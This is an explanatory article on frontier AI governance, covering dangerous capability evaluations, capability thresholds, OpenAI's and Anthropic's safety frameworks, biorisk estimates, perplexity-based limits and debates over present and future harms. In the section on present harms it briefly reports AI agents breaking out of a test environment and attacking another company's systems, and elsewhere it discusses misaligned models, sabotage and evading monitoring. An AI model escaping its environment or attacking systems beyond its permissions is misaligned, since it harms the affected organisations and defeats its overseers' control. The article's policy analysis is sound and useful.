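# Frontier AI governance: dangerous capability evaluations, safety frameworks, capability thresholds and access restrictions

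## How frontier AI governance differs from general responsible-AI practice

Frontier AI governance is the set of rules and practices that companies and governments apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Examples from 2026 are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The central idea is that a model's abilities should determine its developer's precautions: how closely the developer guards the model's files, who may use the model, which requests it refuses and, in the extreme case, whether the developer releases it at all.

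Frontier AI governance grew up alongside the older and broader field of responsible AI. Responsible-AI practitioners start from a particular use, such as scoring loan applicants at a bank or flagging sepsis in a hospital. They ask whether that use is fair to the people it affects, keeps their data private, gives accurate results and allows someone to explain a decision. People working on frontier governance ask what a model could enable a person to do, including a person who means harm, before anyone has chosen a use for it.

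### One model as a hiring tool and as an aid to an attacker

A language model used to screen job applications needs testing for racial bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports such a test of fourteen models. It used about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the United States and pairs of fictitious candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender, one with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively White name. Each model answered yes or no to a phone interview for both candidates in 24,024 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced the White-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often, a wider gap than the 1.6 points in an earlier field experiment at 108 Fortune 500 firms. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine of them favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, which is no fairer,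 and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no measurable gap.

Every part of this test depends on how the model is used. It involves a specific task, a specific group of people who could suffer, a standard (equal treatment) and a company that may have to answer for the result. In June 2026, for example, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination. The finding is also narrow, because Gao and colleagues allowed only one-word answers and switched off the reasoning of the newer OpenAI models. An employer with a different prompt or set-up would have to test its own.

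An attacker using the same model picks the task, conceals it from the developer and ignores the rules that apply to banks or hospitals, so the developer has to measure the model's general ability. Anthropic measured both bias and hacking ability in Claude Opus 5. Its bias was about the same as that of the earlier Opus 4.8. It was better at hacking than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5, and it was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws. A recruiter switching from Opus 4.8 would have noticed little difference, but a security team would have had to prepare for attackers with a stronger tool. Anthropic based its restrictions on this hacking ability. Opus 5 may look for flaws in source code, which helps defenders, but its safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, a technique more common among attackers.

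A model without dangerous capabilities can also do harm in a sensitive setting. For example, a model too weak to help any hacker can still unfairly turn away thousands of applicants. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, warned that models with dangerous enough abilities "could pose risks even in seemingly low-risk domains", and they wanted tools for judging both the setting and the model. Older responsible-AI tools are also harder to apply to newer models because these models are general and it is difficult to design good tests for them. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) lists both problems among the reasons why some policy assumptions from before generative AI no longer hold.

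### From threat to decision

A developer that follows the frontier approach first identifies a threat, a plausible way a model could contribute to catastrophe. The three most common threats in company policies are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The developer then runs a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, even if it would not do so in normal use. It compares the result with a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as refusals, filters, monitoring, limits on access or protection of the model's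 files against theft. Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, release it under restrictions, hold it back or stop developing it. A frontier safety framework is the published policy in which a company links these steps.

Shevlane and colleagues suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Good behavior in ordinary conversation therefore does not count when evaluators test what a model can do, but it is used later as evidence that the safeguards work.

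OpenAI went through the whole sequence with GPT-6 Astra, starting with the threat of a system that could break into well-defended computers unaided. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* sets out two ways a model can reach the company's "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity. One is to find zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) of every severity in many hardened critical systems and build working attacks on them, with no human intervention. The other is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra reached this level. The company encrypted the saved copies of the model, isolated it more strictly, monitored its work and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also paused internal work that did not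 yet comply. It released the model on 3 September 2026 with added protection against misuse.

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Astra's also covers the older concerns of general responsible-AI practice. OpenAI tested the model's answers to health questions, its factual errors and its conversations with users under 18, and found improvements over the previous model in all three areas. These improvements could not offset the Critical rating, because the threshold concerns only what the model can attack.

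### Origins, 2023 to 2024

Developers were already testing models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness when, in May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues proposed adding tests for extreme risks, meaning harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable disruption to the political order. They left out harm from models that do important jobs badly, which they thought existing tests could handle, and harm that depends mostly on wider social forces, about which testing a model reveals less. Much of the later disagreement over priorities concerns these two omissions.

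Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) explained in *Frontier AI Regulation* why rules for particular sectors would miss some of the most serious risks. Dangerous abilities can appear without the developer expecting or noticing them, and users can add more after release by training the model further or connecting it to tools. Safeguards on a released model can fail because attackers keep trying to break them. Abilities also spread. Within a week of Meta giving approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users had posted the model's files on public websites. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that self-regulation would be enough and called for safety standards, reporting to regulators and some means of enforcement, possibly licences.

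Companies nonetheless began publishing safety frameworks before laws required them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a draft of its Preparedness Framework. Under that draft, OpenAI could deploy only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative and has since changed some of them. In the 2023 draft, a model counted as Critical in cybersecurity if it could produce working attacks across *all* software projects, while the current threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies.

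### The dispute over present and future harms

Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind co-wrote both 2023 papers, which has contributed to a persistent objection. The science writer Philip Ball holds that the industry itself imposed the story of AI destroying humanity, and in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* he urges readers to challenge it. The title of Ball (2026) states his complaint: *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in AI, puts more emphasis on responsibility. She argues that talk of extinction can draw attention away from present harms and from the people accountable for them, according to NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today’s harms* (2026). On this view, regulators who spend time on hypothetical attacks have less time to audit hiring software.

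Researchers have tested part of this complaint, the claim that alarm about future AI risks reduces public concern about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which participants read different accounts of AI risk. DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, puts the number of participants at more than 10,000 across the United States and Britain. Those who read dramatic warnings remained, as a group, highly concerned about current problems. This is good evidence against the claim, but it doesn't show whether research grants and legislators' time have shifted away from current problems, which is the more practical half of the complaint.

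The suspicion about motives has less support. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The survey shows that the worry is common among people with no financial stake in AI companies, though it cannot show that the danger is real.

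The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more demanding objection. They accept that AI can cause serious harm but dispute the remedy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argued that society should treat AI as it treated electricity or the internet, by regulating consequential uses and relying on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, to protect against catastrophe. They sharpened the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had written that AI was abnormal enough to justify keeping some products off the market.

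Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. States could limit the spread of the bomb, at enormous cost, because it is hard to build one without enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck. The techniques are widely known, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by a few months. A government that tried to hold dangerous abilities back would therefore delay their spread by only months. To delay it longer, it would have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, with no obvious stopping point. These measures would burden toolmakers and ordinary users, who have done no harm. Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into defences that help wherever an attack originates: bounties for reporting software flaws, AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.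 They note that programs that hunt for software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and that defenders adopted them.

They concede that an attacker does not have to wait for the slow organisational change that delays AI's economic effects. They also do not expect the AI transition to be smooth, and point out that the early internet had a period when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading websites.

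Those who favour governing the model itself reply that use-based governance corrects harms after they occur, and that some harms can't be corrected. Biased hiring can be, though slowly. Researchers can measure the gap, courts can hear claims, and developers can retrain their models. The gap closed between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5.4-mini, but too late for applicants whom earlier systems had turned down. In contrast, a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI's 2023 draft gave a more extreme example when explaining its Critical threshold in biology, which was that a new agent comparable to the most dangerous known pathogens could kill millions.

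*Radical Optionality* (2026) argues that the institutions needed to govern very powerful AI take years to build, so a society that waits for dangerous abilities to arrive will start too late. The argument assumes, without defending it, a real possibility that AI will be as consequential as the industrial revolution within ten years. In cybersecurity, though, the case for building these institutions early no longer depends on a forecast, because harms are already occurring, just as biased hiring is. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that deployed models did not appear to have abilities that posed severe risks. By September 2026, OpenAI was selling a model it rated Critical. Millar's *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (2026) lists incidents from that summer, including OpenAI agents breaking out of a test environment and attacking the systems of Hugging Face, another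 AI company.

This narrows the disagreement. Kapoor and Narayanan regard testing before release as a mild intervention which, done well, could give defenders time to prepare, and they accept that limits on access might help in the short run. They oppose a standing power to forbid releases. If open-weight models do follow within months, a restriction only postpones the harm unless defenders use the delay to build resilience. But without any delay, even with work on resilience, hospitals and small agencies would have to patch their systems while attackers already have the tool. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming.

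## How a capability threshold is derived from a possible harm

To derive a capability threshold, a developer starts from a harm it wants to prevent and works back to an ability it can test. OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity, for example, describes abilities such as breaking into hardened systems unaided, not the deaths or financial losses it is meant to help prevent.

### From the harm to the test

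Deriving a capability threshold starts with choosing how much harm is tolerable, stated as a severity and a likelihood. A developer might decide that its model may add at most a 0.01% chance per year of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. No experiment can settle this figure, because it is a judgement about which risks are worth taking and who should bear them.

The developer then describes a scenario, specifying who attacks what target and with what skills, money and time. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, suggests looking for worst cases in past disasters, such as the NotPetya malware attack, and in surveys of experts. It also suggests writing down every assumption about the attacker. The developer divides the scenario into the stages an attacker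 must complete, which security specialists call a kill chain, and looks for the bottleneck, the stage that now stops most attackers.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through the first stage of an attack, a 2% chance at the second and a 50% chance at the third. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.5%. A model that raised the second-stage chance to 20% would make success ten times as likely, while a model that made the first stage certain would only double the chance of success. The capability threshold should therefore describe help with the second stage, which is the bottleneck.

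Most companies treat expertise as the bottleneck for biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that their frameworks share one core threshold, with small variations: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. It also acknowledges that information may not be enough for someone who has no laboratory and cannot get the materials. If a lack of laboratories and materials is what stops attackers, a model could cross the threshold without adding much danger. In cybersecurity, the companies have two core thresholds because they see two bottlenecks. One is novices' lack of skill. The other is the limited number and working hours of skilled attackers, which a model would remove as a constraint if it could carry out whole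 attacks by itself.

Finally, the developer chooses a test that a model without the ability would fail. For biology, it might ask non-experts to do harmless laboratory work that needs the same skills, some with the model's help and some without. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that judging whether AI raises biological risk requires both a sound account of how it would do so and a robust test of that account. For example, even an excellent test of virology knowledge is of little use if attackers fail because they lack equipment.

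### Why frameworks rarely set a limit on risk itself

A developer could skip most of these steps by setting a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, and comparing each model's estimated risk with it. Frameworks mostly use capability thresholds instead, which the Frontier Model Forum explains as a compromise. Risk is the underlying concern, but estimates of it are too uncertain to apply reliably. Capabilities indicate risk less directly, but developers can test for them.

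A drawback of this compromise is that many companies leave out the first step of the derivation, defining how much risk they would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks, and every company got less than 25% on this step. A company that states no tolerance still has one in effect, since its choice of safeguards leaves some risk in place, but outsiders can't examine it or notice when the company loosens it. The wording of the thresholds makes this harder still, because most depend on a word such as "significant" or "meaningful", and the developer decides what counts.

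Stelling and colleagues want companies to use both kinds of threshold. A company would state how much risk it will tolerate, set a required level of protection for each level of ability, and publish its reasoning for why the remaining risk is within that tolerance. This is reasonable in principle, but how much it would achieve depends on whether anyone can calculate the remaining risk accurately enough to be useful.

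### A worked example with expert estimates

The best-known attempt to supply the numbers for biology is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert put this at 0.3%, or 1.5% assuming language models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

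Expected deaths are the chance of the event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. At the minimum toll of 100,000, the abilities raise expected deaths from 300 a year (a 0.3% chance) to 1,500 (a 1.5% chance), an increase of 1,200. These figures are averages over many imagined years, and in nearly all of those years the event kills nobody. The table changes one input at a time and ends with a separate estimate.

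| Assumption | Annual chance before and after | Deaths per event | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey medians, minimum toll | 0.3% → 1.5% | 100,000 | 1,200 |
| A deadlier epidemic | 0.3% → 1.5% | 1,000,000 | 12,000 |
| Risk doubles instead of rising fivefold | 0.3% → 0.6% | 100,000 | 300 |
| Low starting risk, fivefold rise | 0.005% → 0.025% | 100,000 | 20 |
| High starting risk, fivefold rise | 1% → 5% | 100,000 | 4,000 |
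| Safeguards remove 90% of the rise | 0.3% → 0.42% | 100,000 | 120 |
| *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | 0.15% → 1.0% | about 1.4 million (implied) | 12,000 |

Forecasters have given both the low and high starting risks as answers. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, again found a median of 0.3% for 2028, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200. (The question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion.) The forecasters' record of accuracy did not settle the disagreement. Those who had best predicted the result of a laboratory trial gave a median of 0.18%, not far from the rest, and skill at predicting a trial may not carry over to events this rare.

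The fivefold rise is also less reliable than it looks. It compares two medians, and the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other. More importantly, the experts were describing a world in which models have these abilities. That world would differ from the present in other ways, perhaps with better vaccines as well as better-equipped attackers, so the models may not account for the whole rise.

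*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, tries to trace the causal link directly. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report estimates the added harm at 12,000 expected deaths, or about $100 billion. That total implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. This assumption, more than any disagreement about probability, explains why the total is ten times the 1,200 in the table's first row.

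Suppose that a government allowed AI to add 100 expected deaths a year. With the survey's medians and the minimum toll, safeguards would have to remove 92% of the added risk. If the epidemic killed a million people, they would have to remove 99%. With the low starting risk, the added 20 deaths would already be within the limit and the developer would need no safeguards. A company with a risk threshold could defend any of these conclusions by choosing its inputs, which is a strong argument for basing the threshold on an ability instead. The uncertainty would remain, however, because whoever decides that an ability is dangerous enough to require safeguards relies on some estimate like these, usually an unstated one.

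### Compute, test scores and described abilities

A developer still has to decide what to measure. The easiest option is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A common approximation is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so a developer can estimate the total before training starts. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations.

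Compute is a poor guide to ability, however, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A rule that covered only models above that amount would have missed them. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends using compute only as a first filter, then comparing the model with one whose abilities are already known.

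Test scores measure dangerous abilities more directly. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies some way behind the leaders, leaves blanks for a company to fill in with a maximum score for each subject. One of its examples is a multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols, on which human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%. A company would set its maximum well below the experts' score and would test any model that reached it more thoroughly. Such a score is an indicative threshold, meaning that reaching it is evidence of a dangerous ability but not proof. Anyone can check whether a model has reached the threshold, but a person can answer questions about a protocol correctly and still fail to carry it out in the lab.

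Thresholds that describe an ability, such as "significantly helps a novice", stay closest to the scenario that worried the developer. They are also the hardest to apply, since two evaluators can look at the same results and disagree about whether the help is significant. In practice, the measures work best in sequence: compute to select which models to examine, scores to identify which need closer study, and the described ability to determine which need stronger safeguards.

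All of these except compute share the weakness that somebody has to think of the danger first. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already listed. This gap is one reason a more general measure is appealing.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a measure. Developers train a language model first by having it predict the next token in a vast body of text, a stage known as pretraining. Perplexity shows how well it has learned to do this. Take a text of N tokens that the model has not seen, and let pᵢ be the probability the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. Then:

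log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, when the logarithms are natural. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing each time between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the cross-entropy loss or the pretraining loss.

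*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI methods draw on an intelligence that comes from this one process, and that perplexity therefore tracks progress better than a collection of separate tests. Pachocki published the figures for OpenAI's models and predicted "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, without knowing what these would be. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. He gave a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning as an example of a sufficient advance. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called more broadly for limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on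 how much smarter than people AI can get*).

The published figures show why OpenAI considers the matter urgent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted a trend to them and found that log-perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the change could be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that the sample is small. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus said, in a personal capacity, that perplexity is a much better basis for limits than compute, because more efficient use of compute accounts for much of the recent acceleration. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) collects these reactions.

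Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The most serious problem is that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a composite measure of ability. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's argument, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. thezvi points out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between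 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have barely registered the arrival of models that reason at length before they answer.

Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond to a limit. First, they could worsen a model's perplexity without making the model less capable. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could have any level of capability. Second, companies could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some of its recent incidents.

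Ivanov also estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among nineteen open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, scores rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year when perplexity stayed the same. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, a cap could roughly halve the pace of progress at most. The effect might be smaller, because companies would have a strong incentive to work harder on improvements the cap didn't restrict.

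The problem of comparing companies is easier to solve. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 700 on a passage. The one that divides it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.7 per token, and the one that divides it into 1,400 has a loss of 0.5. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead removes the difference, and OpenAI employees quickly said that such adjustments were easy.

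Pachocki allowed for other measurements, so the objection about reinforcement learning applies in full only to a limit on perplexity alone. Kaplan would add measurements of a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The deeper problem is that nobody can yet say which abilities appear at which perplexity, so nobody can derive a limit of 0.7, or any other figure, from a harm. A sudden fall in perplexity is a good reason to test a model more widely, but it cannot show which safeguards the model needs.

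### Safety buffers and the "cannot rule out" rule

Even a well-chosen threshold is of little use if a developer takes months to discover that a model has crossed it. Developers therefore need a buffer between the test result that prompts them to act and the capability level at which they think the danger begins. Under METR's template, a developer would publish two scores for each dangerous capability: the score below which it is confident that a model lacks the capability, and its best estimate of how a model with the capability would score.

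The size of the buffer depends on how much a model can improve between tests. Under the template, a company repeats its full tests at least every six months, and also when a new model has four times the effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) of the last one tested. If scores rise by six points with each doubling of effective compute, a fourfold increase is two doublings and adds twelve points. A company that expects danger at a score of 70% should therefore act at 58% or lower. It should leave a further margin for improvements after training, such as better tools and prompts.

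This calculation assumes steady improvement, but dangerous abilities may appear suddenly. Stelling and colleagues give this as a reason for having margins, and it also means that a margin based on past trends may be too small. The pace of improvement can change too. In OpenAI's figures, log-perplexity fell by 0.011 in six months at the earlier rate and falls by 0.078 in six months at the rate since February 2026, so a six-month interval that seemed cautious in 2024 now covers far more progress.

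The template also puts the burden of proof on the company, which must apply the safeguards for a dangerous ability, or halt development and deployment, unless it can rule the ability out. To rule it out, the company has to find a task that any model with the ability should manage, then show that its own model fails even after a serious effort to make it succeed. That effort might include training the model on the task, giving it tools and running several copies together, as a determined attacker could.

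The rule gives companies a reason to test well, because they must act whenever poor testing leaves doubt. If they had to act only on proof of danger, they would benefit from weak tests, which are less likely to find it. The rule also favors the mistake that is easier to correct. A developer can relax safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, but it cannot retrieve a stolen or openly released model.

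The rule's drawback is that doubts about a model's safety grow faster than evidence that it is dangerous. As models improve, they pass the simpler tasks, and the test can then no longer rule out the dangerous ability, even though it doesn't show that a model has it. The company must then build a harder test or restrict a model that may be harmless, and much of the burden falls on legitimate researchers in biology or security. The rule is easiest to defend as a temporary measure while better tests are being developed.

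### Absolute and marginal risk

So far the calculation has treated a model as if it were the only one. It therefore measures absolute risk, the whole danger from a model, rather than marginal risk, which is what the model adds to the danger from everything else people can already use. If an attacker could get the same help from a free model, a new one may have a high absolute risk but almost no marginal risk.

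The argument for judging by marginal risk is that a company that withholds an ability already available elsewhere burdens its honest users and protects nobody, since attackers will use the alternative. Some of its customers may also switch to the alternative, which may have weaker safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, which strengthens this argument.

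Measuring a model's risk against what is already available can hide how small increases accumulate. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophe starts at 0.3%, and twelve successive models each add 0.1 percentage points. Each company can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the chance has risen to 1.5%, the same rise that the experts in the 2025 survey associated with a set of alarming new abilities. Simultaneous releases are a bigger problem for this approach. If two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, each can say that withholding its own would have changed nothing, although together they are responsible for the entire increase. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

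A baseline that is updated over time can hide a growing danger, because each new model looks like a small step from the last. Fixing the baseline prevents this, but the comparison becomes artificial as the baseline ages, since it credits a new model with help that anyone could already get from an older one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in May 2025 OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever was publicly available at the time.

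The two measures suit different decisions. A government deciding whether to stockpile vaccines or screen orders for synthetic DNA needs to know the absolute risk, whichever company it comes from. A company deciding whether to withhold a model has good reason to consider the marginal risk as well, but that depends heavily on which model it uses for comparison. An open-weight model with the same ability is a fair comparison because nobody can withdraw it. A competitor's closed model is a weaker one because the competitor can still add safeguards or restrict access, and is less likely to do so if everyone else treats its model as the standard.

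## What the companies' written frameworks commit them to

Companies write their own frontier safety frameworks and can revise them, so the exact wording matters. A promise to halt development constrains a company more than a promise to explain why it continued. Anthropic and OpenAI, which published the first two frameworks, have diverged on this point since February 2026.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on a page updated on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, from April 2025, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it. Both companies explain their compliance with new laws in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published one in May that describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of how the company manages the most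 serious risks.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Threats covered | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and deploy them | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 |
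| Novel weapons | Model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development | Critical: model enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat unaided |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: model automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: working zero-day attacks on many hardened critical systems, or novel attack strategies, unaided |
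| AI research | Model can "fully substitute" for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress | High: equivalent to giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Critical: "fully automated AI R&D" |
| Misaligned AI | People rely heavily on the model, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier | No separate threshold |
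| Required safeguards | For weapons, filters, access controls and security at least as strong as those of 2025; for other threats, published plans and risk assessments | High: security controls, plus protection against misuse before release (biology and cyber). Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by a Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse decisions |
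| If safeguards are not ready | No general promise to stop; promises to delay in two situations that depend on rivals | High: no release. Critical: "halt further development" |

The two companies also define disaster differently. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the worst outcomes, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and gives no figure. Neither says how likely the harm must be for the risk to be unacceptable.

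Anthropic and OpenAI set similar thresholds for known weapons, since both concern a model helping a novice who would otherwise fail. For novel weapons, Anthropic's threshold concerns a programme that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model that could replace the specialist would cross the threshold even if the team still did all the laboratory work. OpenAI's threshold for novel weapons covers either an expert working with the model or a model connected to equipment that needs no human involvement.

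### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI rates a capability High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, such as terrorism with known pathogens. It rates a capability Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must have them in place during development, whether or not it plans a release, because insiders could misuse the model, thieves could steal it, or it could act on its own.

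OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds for AI self-improvement are far apart. A High model would help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good engineering assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical requires either an AI research scientist better than any human or a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation every four weeks, which implies a 2024 pace of about twenty weeks. OpenAI calls this second criterion a lagging indicator, and the lag is serious because three months at that pace would produce three new generations of models before anyone could confirm that the threshold had been crossed.

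To decide whether a model has reached a capability level, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an indicative threshold chosen in advance. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms. The group can conclude that the model has reached the level, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. If the model has reached the level, a second document, the Safeguards Report, describes how the harm could occur, what would prevent it and how much risk would remain. The group then makes a recommendation, but it has no veto, and the chief executive can decide without it.

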